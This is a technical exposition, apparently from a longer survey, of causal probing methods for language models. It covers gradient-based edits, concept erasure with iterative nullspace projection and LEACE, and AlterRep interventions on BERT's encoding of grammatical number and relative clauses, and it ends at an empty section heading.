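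They tested the edit on 41 natural sentences and 369 nonsense variants, in which random words of the same grammatical type replace the originals. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones. The first increase is a net gain of only three sentences, from 32 to 35 out of 41. If the edit had changed just three answers, each equally likely to become right or wrong, all three would have improved one time in eight. The net gain of 18 nonsense sentences is better evidence, although all 369 derive from the same 41 originals.

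The edit also failed to correct most of the errors, about two thirds on natural sentences and five sixths on nonsense ones. Either the step was often too small or many errors arise after the network reads the subject.

One of the sentences begins "An official estimate issued in 2003". Without the edit, the network gave "suggest" a slightly higher score than "suggests" (−5.70 versus −5.75, where higher means more probable). The edit raised "suggests" to −5.69 and lowered "suggest" to −6.44, so nearly all of the change came from the wrong form becoming less likely. The scores of "in" and "2003" changed by less than 0.03. Perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, also changed little on a small set of sentences.

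After the edit, the classifiers predicted grammatical number more accurately. The edit was designed to produce this improvement at the subject, but the improvement also lasted through the following words, sometimes growing, and appeared in the gates, which the edit had changed only indirectly.

### Repairing the code or supplying the answer

Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that their classifiers detect features the LSTM uses, not patterns that happen to match the labels. The result supports part of this conclusion, because adjusting the memory along a classifier's direction can turn out to have no effect.

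In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) found such directions in the transformer Llama-2-7B. They fitted linear probes to predict people's birth years from its activations, then edited one person's activation so that its value along the probe's direction matched another person's. This should have moved the model's predicted decade of birth towards the second person's. With a probe fitted by ordinary least squares, the prediction error was 13.7, the same as with no edit. Using a probe fitted with a penalty on large weights reduced the error to 7.1, although that probe fitted the birth years less closely. In a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, the unpenalised probe predicted its target better than the penalised one even on new data, but edits along its direction still did almost nothing.

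The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. Along each principal direction of the data (perpendicular axes along which the activations vary independently), the weight is

covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where λ is the penalty and n the number of examples. With no penalty, a direction along which activations hardly vary can receive a huge weight because of a tiny correlation. Emneby and colleagues' analysis covers probes that predict continuous quantities, not classifiers of singular and plural. The LSTM's classifiers did at least find directions that matter, since moving along them changed the verb.

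It is harder to show that the edit repaired the network's own representation of number. The label y is the answer to the agreement test, so every edit pushes towards the correct verb. Editing along any direction that affects the later choice between singular and plural verbs would therefore raise accuracy, even if the network doesn't normally store number there. *Recoding latent sentence representations* describes a similar problem in its experiments. A gradient computed from the correct next word gives the model information about that word, so it would be unfair to let the model predict the word again.

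The edit's timing is some evidence for repair, because at least three words separate subject and verb in these sentences, so the edit's effect has to last through several updates of the memory. A change to the network's long-range store for number would last that long, but so would other changes to the cell state if the LSTM's forget gates stay open.

A few controls would help to decide the matter.

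- Push towards the wrong number. Accuracy should fall, which would show that the edit controls the verb instead of making sentences easier in general. This would not identify the route, because a wrong answer can also arrive from outside the network's usual code.
- Push equally far along random directions, one way for singular and the opposite way for plural. If this works as well, the classifier's direction has no special role.
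- Use the classifier's own guess as the label. The edit then strengthens what the network already encodes and adds no knowledge of the answer. A gain would suggest that the right number was present but too weak.
- After the subject, hold units 776 and 988 at the values they take without the edit. If the edit works by restoring the long-range store, most of its benefit should disappear.

Giulianelli and colleagues report only adjustments towards the correct number. Later work on BERT added several of the missing controls. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) edited in both directions and tried random subspaces. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) induced agreement errors.

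### Two valid readings of one sentence

A sentence with two correct answers avoids part of the problem. *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) gave BERT sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ... falling", where the ellipsis marks a hidden verb. The verb should be "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" starts a new clause. Editing an activation towards the first reading should make "were" more likely, and editing the same activation towards the second should make "was" more likely.

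Tucker and colleagues used probes that predict sentence structure instead of number. A distance probe predicts how many steps separate two words in the sentence's grammatical tree, and a depth probe predicts how far each word lies below the top. Some of the distance probes were non-linear, with two or three layers. Such a probe has no single direction w, because its gradient changes with the activation. They therefore kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activation in many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time, until the probe's error had not improved for 5,000 steps. *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (2022) contrasts this procedure with the single update that Giulianelli and colleagues made.

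With the three-layer distance probe, edits toward the plural reading raised the probability of plural verbs significantly more than edits toward the singular reading did, in layers 4 to 21 of a 24-layer BERT. Edits through the depth probe had no consistent effect, although that probe also predicted its target well. Tucker and colleagues then tested a version of BERT trained further on answering questions. The probes could still recover sentence structure from it, but no probe's edits consistently changed its answers. The researchers suggested that this model might not use the structure, but acknowledged that they could not prove it.

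### How a second copy can hide a feature's use

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) found in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* that this null result was probably misleading, because a network may store the same information twice. Suppose an activation has two entries, each of which independently encodes "singular" as 1 and "plural" as −1. The later layers read only the first entry, but the probe has learned to read only the second. A gradient edit towards plural then changes (1, 1) to (1, −1). The probe now outputs "plural", but the network still produces a singular verb, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the network does not use number.

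To check for redundancy in BERT, the researchers split each 768-number activation in half and estimated how much information each half carried about a word's depth in the tree. The halves carried 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a unit of information), and the whole carried 2.7. If the halves had held separate information, the whole would have carried about 4.8.

They fix this by training the probe with dropout, which hides a new random share of its inputs in each batch. A probe that relied on one copy would fail whenever dropout removed that copy, so training favours probes that read every copy. When they switch dropout off for the edit, the gradient reaches both entries, and (1, 1) becomes (−1, −1).

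These dropout probes produced much larger effects in the question-answering model. An example question is "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?", where the answer depends on whether "the men" belongs with "the women". The 2022 experiments also used a smaller BERT and trained the probes for longer, so dropout may not account for all of the difference from the 2021 results. But within the 2022 experiments, probes without dropout had weaker or noisier effects than probes with it. Dropout made the probes worse at predicting sentence structure, so the more accurate probes were again less useful for guiding edits.

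Editing every copy makes the test more sensitive but less precise, because it can show that the network uses at least one copy but not which one. Some null results also remain ambiguous even with dropout. In two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, no edit moved the predicted probabilities by more than 1%. But both models answered "yes" to every test item even before the edit, so the test had little chance of showing an effect.

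Tucker and colleagues also used the edits to correct mistakes. They wrote 288 questions in which the verb's number identifies the right noun, such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" Editing the question-answering model's fourth-layer activations towards the correct structure improved its answers. As with the LSTM, the researchers supplied the correct analysis, but here their tests on ambiguous sentences had separately shown evidence that the model responds to either reading.

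### Why gradient edits can act like adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small, calculated change to an input that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. The usual way to find one for an image is to follow the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the pixels. Gradient editing does the same with a probe, changing the activation instead of an image. It follows whichever direction changes the probe's output fastest, which may not be the direction in which activations vary with grammatical number in ordinary sentences.

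Such routes are easy to find in high dimensions. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack, moves every neuron by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. For a linear probe, this changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 768 neurons, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the change is 7.7, enough to turn a score of −3 (5% singular) into 4.7 (99% singular). Moving each neuron by the same amount in a random direction would typically change the score by about 0.3. An edit calculated from the gradient can therefore reverse the probe's output while barely altering what later layers respond to, which would produce a false negative.

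A larger edit risks the opposite mistake, because it may change the output by disturbing other features. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, describe the 2021 method as equivalent to a targeted attack with no limit on its size, and warn of indiscriminate damage. In their own experiments on word meaning, they limited the change to each neuron to 0.1. The 2022 results may show such damage. On the questions about keys and cabinets, the probes with the most dropout became less helpful when the edits reduced their error to its lowest levels. Tucker and colleagues suspect that the activations had left their natural distribution.

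In 2021 they had argued that their edits differ from attacks because both target readings are valid and because they look for changes in the model's output as well as the probe's. The second point is stronger, because an edit that exploited only a quirk of the probe would be unlikely to push the verb towards plural for one reading and singular for the other. But even when the target reading is valid, the edit may reach it in an unnatural way and change other features in the process.

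One way to check an edit is to read the edited activation with a second probe that was not used to make the edit. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, trained such probes on separate sentences, one for the subject's number and one for the number of another noun just before the verb. In BERT's last layer, gradient edits usually changed the subject's number as intended, according to the first probe, but also considerably disturbed the second probe's reading of the other noun. Edits in earlier layers better balanced changing the first reading with preserving the second. Two probes can agree even when an edit is unnatural, since probes trained on similar data can share the same weaknesses.

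## Erasing grammatical number from BERT

In erasure, the researcher removes a feature from the network's activations and checks whether the network gets worse at a task that requires it. Unlike a gradient edit towards the correct verb, erasure can't help the network by supplying the answer.

Much of this work used BERT. In the agreement test, a mask token replaces the verb that BERT has to predict. The token is the same for every verb, so the activation at the verb's position starts with no information about grammatical number. That information has to come from the rest of the sentence as the activations, each a list of 768 numbers, pass through BERT's 12 layers.

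### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual erasure procedure to remove gender from word representations. The procedure has four steps.

1. Train a linear probe to read the feature from a set of activations. Call its weights θ.
2. Remove each activation's component along θ by multiplying the activation by P = I − θθᵀ/‖θ‖². I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing by itself, and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ.
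3. Train a new probe on the edited activations. It usually still beats guessing, because other directions also correlate with the feature.
4. Remove the new probe's direction as well, and continue until a new probe does no better than always guessing the commonest value.

If θ is (3, 4) and the activation is (2, 1), their dot product is 10 and the squared length of θ is 25. The projection subtracts 10/25 of θ from the activation and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with θ is 0. Every edited activation lies in the probe's null space, the set of points that θ maps to zero, so the probe gives them all the same score. The edit has to remove the component along θ completely. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) explains that if an edit only shrinks this component, a newly trained probe can compensate with larger weights.

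Each round removes one dimension for a feature with two values, and up to k dimensions for a feature with k values. The procedure only prevents linear probes from recovering the feature. After 35 rounds on word representations, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network still reached 85.0%.

### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used this procedure to find out which properties of a word BERT relies on when predicting it. The researchers erased six properties, one at a time, from BERT's final activations and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the experiment below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it was about 94% accurate before any edit. All figures are percentages except the number of directions.

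| Erased property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest value | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (subject, object and so on) | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine word class | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse word class (noun, verb and so on) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
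| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last column shows the first control, which removes 264 random directions. Removing any 264 directions might harm BERT, so erasing a property is evidence that BERT uses it only if the erasure does more harm than this control.

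The second control tests selectivity. Elazar and colleagues attached the correct value of the erased property to each activation and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the loss. Accuracy recovered for every property except grammatical relation, where it was 73.8%. They acknowledge that even a full recovery doesn't rule out other damage, because the retrained layer may use the added label to compensate for that damage. When the word is masked, the label also gives BERT a hint about the answer. With the coarse word class attached, accuracy on masked words was 66.5%, higher than BERT's 57.0% with no edit.

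Probe accuracy did not predict how much erasing a property harmed word prediction (rank correlation about 0.09, p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but phrase boundaries are a clear counterexample. Probes identified them at well above the guessing rate, yet erasing them slightly improved word prediction.

In the most convincing result, Elazar and colleagues erased coarse word class from the activations of masked words, and BERT's accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, while its accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 3,982 times, up from 200 before the erasure. Removing random directions left accuracy on determiners at 83.5%. Harding requires this kind of expected change, since a model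 that has lost word class should confuse word classes.

### Erasing number layer by layer

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) applied amnesic probing to subject-verb agreement. BERT must use number to solve this task, so they could test which encoding of number it uses and in which layers. Their sentences came from a Wikipedia collection that labels the position and number of each subject and verb. They trained separate probes on nouns, visible verbs, masked verbs, and a mixture of nouns and verbs.

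They measured how much information about number a linear probe could extract, using a restricted version of mutual information:

I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h).

Here the two uncertainties are the lowest average losses a linear probe can reach without and with the activation. If singular and plural are equally common, the first is 1 bit, so a probe with an average loss of 0.1 bits extracts 0.9 bits. This quantity can't exceed the mutual information I(Z; h), which also counts information that a linear probe can't extract.

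For nouns and visible verbs, probes extracted nearly all the information about number in every layer. For masked verbs, they extracted none before the first layer and nearly all of it by the middle layers. Lasri and colleagues then erased number at one layer and one position, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much agreement accuracy fell. The table gives the drop in percentage points. Layer 0 refers to the word representations that enter the first layer.

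| Layer | Directions removed at the subject | Drop in accuracy | Directions removed at the masked verb | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 32 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 to 5 | 22 to 70 | 27 to 32 | 13 to 30 | 0 to 1 |
| 6 | 48 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| 7 | 52 | 9 | 44 | 0 |
| 8 | 64 | 4 | 24 | 0 |
| 9 | 39 | 0 | 22 | 9 |
| 10 | 22 | 0 | 22 | 29 |
| 11 | 39 | 0 | 26 | 33 |
| 12 | 26 | 0 | 33 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by at most one point, except at layer 0, where it lowered accuracy by six points at the subject and three at the verb.

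Erasing number at the subject hurts BERT's performance in the early layers, before the information has reached the verb, but not from layer 9 on. Erasing it at the verb hurts performance only in later layers. Probes can already detect number at the verb in layer 7, but erasing it there has no effect because later layers supply it again. If Lasri and colleagues had tested only that layer and position, they might have concluded that BERT ignores the number encoded there.

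Even after the largest drop, 33 points, BERT chooses the right form in most sentences, but this doesn't show that it retains information about number. If singular and plural aren't equally common in the test sentences, a model with no information about the subject can score above 50% by always choosing the more common form. Lasri and colleagues use this strategy as their baseline.

### Separate codes for nouns and verbs

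BERT seems to encode number differently in nouns and verbs, although a probe trained on a mixture of the two predicted number almost perfectly for both. Probes trained separately on nouns and verbs pointed in roughly opposite directions in the first six layers and were mostly perpendicular in later layers. Lasri and colleagues note that some words, such as "hit", are both singular nouns and plural verbs, which may explain why a probe trained on one class got the other wrong in the lowest layer.

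One experiment tested whether BERT uses a shared code for number or separate codes for nouns and verbs. Removing the number directions learned from verbs did not hurt agreement when applied to the subject, and neither did removing those learned from nouns when applied to the masked verb. Removing directions learned from nouns and verbs together hurt agreement at the subject but had little effect at the verb. BERT therefore relies on separate codes, which was not apparent from the accuracy of the probe trained on both.

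The swap is also a stronger control than removing random directions. On average, k random directions out of 768 carry k/768 of an activation's squared length, or about 3% for 26 directions, so removing them should rarely matter. Directions learned by a probe may carry much more. The swapped erasers also removed learned directions, but did no harm at the other position.

### How number travels from subject to verb

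The layer results suggest that information about number reaches the verb's position by about layer 8. Lasri and colleagues place the transfer between layers 3 and 8, but acknowledge that erasure alone can't identify the exact layers. They blocked attention between chosen positions to trace the route that information takes.

Blocking attention from the verb to the subject lowered agreement accuracy by about 10 points at most, and blocking it only in layers 6 to 10 had nearly the full effect. Preventing every position from attending to the subject lowered accuracy by up to 40 points, with the largest effect for layers 2 to 8. Blocking a single layer had almost no effect in either case. Lasri and colleagues conclude that most of the information about the subject's number reaches the verb indirectly, through other words.

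The experiment shows that the indirect route exists and is usually enough when the direct one is unavailable. It gives weaker evidence of how much each route carries in the intact network, because the indirect route may compensate for losing the direct one, as backup attention heads do after an ablation. Blocking all attention to the subject is also a much broader intervention. It prevents even the subject's position from attending to itself, so some of the extra harm may be unrelated to the route that number takes.

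### Why iterative projection removes too much

Iterative projection relies on a probe's weights pointing only along the target feature. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can fail even when the feature alone would allow perfect accuracy. If a second feature also separates the cases nearest the probe's boundary, a probe trained to maximise the gap between the classes will use both features, because this widens the gap. For example, if a probe for the subject's number also uses the nearest noun's number, projecting out its direction mixes the two features, and later rounds can't undo the damage. In their experiments, the more strongly the target feature correlated with the main task, the more the procedure damaged the information the task needed, until the classifier did no better than chance. They point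 out that amnesic probing treats such a drop in accuracy as evidence that the network uses the target feature.

Repeated projection can remove too much information even when the features are independent. Suppose that number is 1 for singular and −1 for plural, and tense is 1 for present and −1 for past. One neuron holds number plus tense, and a second holds tense alone. The first probe finds the direction (1, −1), which separates singular from plural perfectly. Projecting it out leaves both neurons with the same value, which still correlates with number. A second round therefore removes the only remaining dimension, which erases tense as well as number.

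| State | Original | One round | Two rounds | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, present | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Singular, past | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Plural, present | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Plural, past | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The last two columns show methods that need only one step. Mean projection removes the component along the line between the average singular and plural activations. It erases number here, but it also removes tense from the first neuron. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that one such projection removed gender from word representations about as well as 35 rounds of iterative projection, and changed the rest of the space less.

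### LEACE and its guarantee

LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", leaves tense intact in both neurons. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) derived it in *LEACE* from a theorem about when linear probes fail. No linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss (including the cross-entropy normally used to train probes), exactly when the activations have the same average for every value of the feature. With a convex loss, a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's average activation. If all the classes share one average, the probe can therefore do no better than if it received that average as its input every time.

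Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance, among all edits that multiply by a matrix and add a constant. For a feature with two values, let δ be the difference between the two class averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the neurons vary together. When Σ is invertible, the formula reduces to

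h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The fraction estimates how much of δ the activation contains, using correlations between neurons to discount variation with other causes. In the example, δ is (2, 0) and the fraction is half the difference between the neurons, so the edit removes grammatical number from the first neuron and leaves the tense information.

When Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on BERT, 20 rounds of iterative projection removed 360 dimensions, yet a probe could still predict word class better than chance. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The choice of method also changed where erasure did the most harm, which was layer 6 with iterative projection and layer 11 with LEACE. LEACE did little harm before layer 8.

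In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) ran the comparison with the original controls. The input again included the word, and BERT's accuracy before any edit was 94.1%.

| Word accuracy (%) after removing | Grammatical relation | Fine word class | Coarse word class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection's directions | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
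| Equally many random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection's directions | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| Equally many random directions | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE's directions | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| Equally many random directions | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

For two of the three properties, iterative projection harmed performance less than removing random directions did, so those tests gave no evidence that BERT uses the properties. In each case it had removed over 760 directions, nearly the whole space. Mean projection and LEACE did more harm than the random control for all three properties, but they removed at most 45 directions, which makes the control easy to pass. The size of the effect remains uncertain, because erasing grammatical relation lowers performance by 14.6 points with mean projection and 7.3 with LEACE.

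Because LEACE does so little damage, Belrose and colleagues could erase word class from every layer of a model in turn, which prevents later layers from restoring it in a linear form. In LLaMA-7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.69. They call this strong evidence that such models rely on word class. In three of four Pythia models, however, the loss rose above the 2.66 bits from predicting words by their frequency alone, reaching 3.20 in the largest. Losing word class should not make a model worse than one that ignores context, so at least some of that rise must be general damage.

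### Features that occur together

The guarantee covers the data used to fit the eraser, and it concerns averages over all of that data. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, showed why this matters when two features are correlated. Suppose a researcher wants to erase the number of the noun nearest the verb and keep the subject's number. Suppose also that the subject is singular in 80% of sentences where the nearest noun is singular, and in 20% of those where it is plural. If the erasure were perfect, the average activation would depend only on the subject's number. The averages for the two kinds of nearest noun would then still differ by

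(0.8 − 0.2) × (average for singular subjects − average for plural subjects).

To reduce this difference to zero, LEACE has to either remove the linear signal for the subject's number or leave the nearest noun's number readable among sentences whose subjects have the same number. He et al. proved this for any two correlated binary features, and they found the second failure in all four vision models they tested on photographs of faces. To solve this, they fit LEACE so that the averages match within each value of the feature to be kept. For agreement, a researcher could instead balance the sentences so that the two nouns' numbers are independent.

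### Reading a fall in accuracy

Even if erasing number reduces accuracy to the level of guessing, the drop may come from damage to other information. Removing random directions is a weak test for such damage. A more direct test is to measure performance on a task that doesn't need the erased feature. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used LEACE to erase syntax from a translation model and confirmed that the model could still translate single words almost as well as before.

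Erasure can also test the riskier prediction that a model will improve, rather than lose accuracy. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a stage of training at which a language model did worse than chance at choosing between names. One hypothesis was that a direction encoding whether a name had already appeared caused the errors. Removing that direction should then have improved the model's choices. It made them worse, while removing random directions changed little. This refuted the hypothesis, even though a probe could read the direction.

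Another doubt is that an activation with number erased may resemble nothing that BERT computes in normal use. Canby and colleagues point out that replacing "boy" with "boys" changes a sentence's number, but no replacement gives the subject no number. They scored edits from 0 to 1 by how closely an independent probe's output matched the intended result. In BERT's last layer, erasing number by iterative projection scored 0.33, while reversing it with the same classifiers scored 1.00. They acknowledge that the low score may be partly because the probe was not trained on erased activations. Sentences about "the sheep", which can be singular or plural, might provide a natural comparison for them.

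### When erasure changes nothing

As with gradient edits, a null result may only mean that the eraser missed a copy of the feature. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a linear probe could still predict whether a language model's answer was correct after 32 rounds of iterative projection, with an AUC between 0.58 and 0.75 in five models. The AUC fell to about 0.5, or chance, only with a different linear eraser. Later layers may also rebuild what the eraser removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse word class from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, probes on later layers recovered most of their usual accuracy.

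Even a perfect linear eraser leaves non-linear encodings of number intact. BERT's later layers are non-linear, so they might still extract number from an activation in which no linear probe can detect it. This problem doesn't affect Lasri and colleagues' findings where erasure harmed performance, because the harm shows that BERT relied on something in the linear code. But BERT may have used a non-linear code in the cases where erasure had no effect.

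Non-linear erasers would close this gap, but it is harder to prove that they work. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to compress an activation into a code without the feature, and another to rebuild the activation from that code plus the feature's value. If the code is statistically independent of the feature and the rebuilding is perfect, no probe of any kind can read the feature, and all other information survives. The proof assumes that the feature is independent of all other content, which may not be true of grammatical number in real sentences. It also doesn't guarantee that training will meet those two conditions. *MUtE* (2026) describes general non-linear erasure as an open challenge. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can solve it without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated,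 since an activation could in principle hold a feature in encrypted form.

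## Telling BERT that a verb is inside a relative clause

Iterative nullspace projection erases a feature. In 2021 Ravfogel and colleagues extended it into AlterRep, which instead sets the feature to a value the researcher chooses. They used AlterRep to test whether BERT's choice of verb depends on its encoding of where a relative clause ends.

A relative clause describes a noun, as "the officers love" does in "The skater the officers love is happy". The verb "love", inside the clause, agrees with "officers", and "is", outside it, agrees with "skater". Suppose BERT has to predict the hidden verb in "The skater the officers love ... happy", and an edit makes the activation at that position encode "inside the clause". If BERT uses this feature as English grammar requires, "are" should become more likely, because it agrees with "officers". The edit is meant to change the encoded sentence structure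 without altering grammatical number, so the change in the verb's number should result from the changed structure.

### Turning a rule of grammar into predictions

The same rule predicts how each edit should affect errors in several kinds of sentence.

| Sentence | Edit to "inside" (false) | Edit to "outside" (true) |
|---|---|---|
| The skater that the officers love ... happy | more errors | fewer errors |
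| The skater that the officer loves ... happy | no change | no change |
| The officer ... nice | no change | no change |
| The bankers knew the officer ... nice | no change | no change |

In the second sentence, both nouns are singular, so the correct verb is the same whichever noun it agrees with. The last two sentences have no relative clause, but the hidden verb in the fourth belongs to an embedded clause. Ravfogel and colleagues note that the edit should affect this verb if BERT encodes the boundaries of all embedded clauses in the same way.

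They also predicted that if BERT has one general code for relative clauses, directions learned from one type would work on the others. They used five types, including object relatives ("that the officers love"), subject relatives ("that love the skater") and passive relatives ("that was welcomed by the employee").

Strictly, grammar supports the first row's prediction of more errors only for the two object types, with and without "that", but the main results average over all five types. In "The officers that love the skater", the verb inside the clause also agrees with "officers", so treating the hidden verb as inside should cause no error unless the network favours nouns inside the same clause. The same is true of the passive relatives.

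### How AlterRep sets the feature

AlterRep starts with the probe directions that iterative nullspace projection finds, here from eight rounds. Call them w₁ to w₈, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others, with a positive reading h·wⱼ meaning "inside". The activation then splits into two parts,

h = h_N + Σⱼ (h·wⱼ) wⱼ,

where h_N is the null-space part, which has no component along any of the eight directions. AlterRep keeps h_N and gives every other component the desired sign:

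inside: h⁺ = h_N + α Σⱼ |h·wⱼ| wⱼ

outside: h⁻ = h_N − α Σⱼ |h·wⱼ| wⱼ

Here α multiplies the size of each reading, so it differs from the α in the formula for erasure and reflection. With α = 1, the edit reflects the components that have the wrong sign and leaves the rest unchanged. Ravfogel and colleagues used α = 4. If three of the readings were −0.5, −0.3 and 0.1, the "inside" edit would change them to 2, 1.2 and 0.4, and the "outside" edit would change them to −2, −1.2 and −0.4.

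The directions are perpendicular, so setting one reading doesn't change the others, and all eight probes end up on the chosen side. The edit guarantees this result only for the probes, so its effect on BERT's choice of verb is still a real test. The formula scales the activation's existing reading instead of moving it to a value typical of words inside a clause, so a reading near zero stays near zero.

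To train the probes, the researchers generated 4,800 sentences for each type of relative clause and for each of two types of sentence without a relative clause. The word "book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising particular words.

Every verb in the training sentences was in the past tense. Forms such as "liked" don't show number, so the probes couldn't learn number from verb endings. With present-tense verbs, a direction might have mixed clause membership with verb number, and an edit along it could have changed "is" to "are" without involving the clause. Nouns still show number, so using the past tense makes such mixing unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Measuring errors gives some further protection, because an edit that favoured plural verbs would cause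 errors after singular subjects but prevent them after plural ones, and the two effects would tend to cancel in a balanced set of sentences.

### What the edits did to BERT's verbs

Ravfogel and colleagues edited the activation at the hidden verb's position, one layer at a time, and let BERT compute the remaining layers. The test had 1,750 sentences per construction, all with "is" or "are" as the missing verb. For each sentence they measured

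error probability = P(wrong form) / [P(wrong form) + P(right form)].

On sentences with an attractor inside the relative clause, this averaged 8% before any edit. The edits had the following effects in the 12-layer BERT.

| Sentences | Edit | Largest change in error probability |
|---|---|---|
| With attractors | inside (false) | up 14 points, layer 7 |
| With attractors | outside (true) | down 2 points, layer 6 |
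| With attractors, first answered wrongly | outside (true) | down 16 points, layer 6 |
| Without attractors, or without relative clauses | either | no significant change |

Only edits in layers 5 to 8 had the predicted effects. The 2-point fall is within the margin of error, but BERT already chose the right form in 95% of these sentences, which left little room to improve. Among the sentences BERT first got wrong, the true edit corrected its choice in up to 30%.

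Directions learned from one type of relative clause had a similar but smaller effect on the other types. BERT's encoding of clause boundaries therefore seems partly general and partly specific to each type.

The researchers also applied the procedure to ten random eight-dimensional subspaces. The changes were very small and matched none of the predictions. As with erasure, this control is fairly easy to pass, because so few random directions carry little of the activation. The sentences without attractors are a better control, because the researchers applied the learned edit itself to them and it still had no significant effect.

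In a 24-layer BERT, the predicted changes again appeared in the middle layers, 12 to 17. Three smaller versions, with four or eight layers, each had at least one layer where the false edit raised errors more than random edits did. A two-layer version had no such layer.

Changing the number of directions or the value of α had little effect on the main pattern. But at α = 8, and less so at α = 6, the false edit also raised errors somewhat on the control sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that such large edits may push activations too far from their natural distribution. When Canby and colleagues later used AlterRep to change grammatical number in BERT's last layer, α = 0.1 best balanced changing the target with preserving the number of another noun. They edited a different feature in a different layer, but their result suggests that a much smaller edit can sometimes be enough.

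### What a modest effect supports

At its strongest, the false edit raised the error probability from about 8% to 22%, so BERT still mostly favoured the right verb. If the edited feature alone decided which noun controls the verb, and the edit had changed it completely, the error probability on object relatives should have been close to 100%. The result suggests that the feature contributes to the choice, but not that the feature alone determines it.

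Several things could explain why the effect is small. Eight directions may not capture the whole code. The edit changes only the representation at the hidden verb's position, and later layers can still get the clause's structure from the other words. Subject and passive relatives may also have lowered the average. Editing grammatical number itself, as Hao and Linzen did in 2023, had much larger effects.

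The direction of the effect is more informative than its size. The probes were trained only to detect whether words were inside or outside a clause, in sentences where the verb's form never depended on number, so their training never favoured directions that change "is" to "are". A gradient edit towards the correct verb, by contrast, directly optimizes the outcome that the researcher is testing.

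General damage to BERT's representations could also explain these results. It might raise errors only on sentences with attractors because BERT's preference for the right verb is probably weaker there. The 16-point improvement doesn't rule this out by itself, since the researchers selected those sentences because BERT got them wrong, and any weakening of its preferences would bring the error rate on them down towards 50%. But such weakening should also have raised the error rate on the full set, which started at 8%, and the true edit in layers 5 and 6 lowered it slightly.

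The false edit also tends to be larger. If a probe correctly reads −x before the edit, the false edit moves the reading to 4x, a distance of 5x, while the true edit moves it to −4x, a distance of 3x. This difference in size could explain part of the difference between their effects. A fairer comparison would choose α separately for each edit so that both move the activation equally far.

### Layers where the edit had no effect

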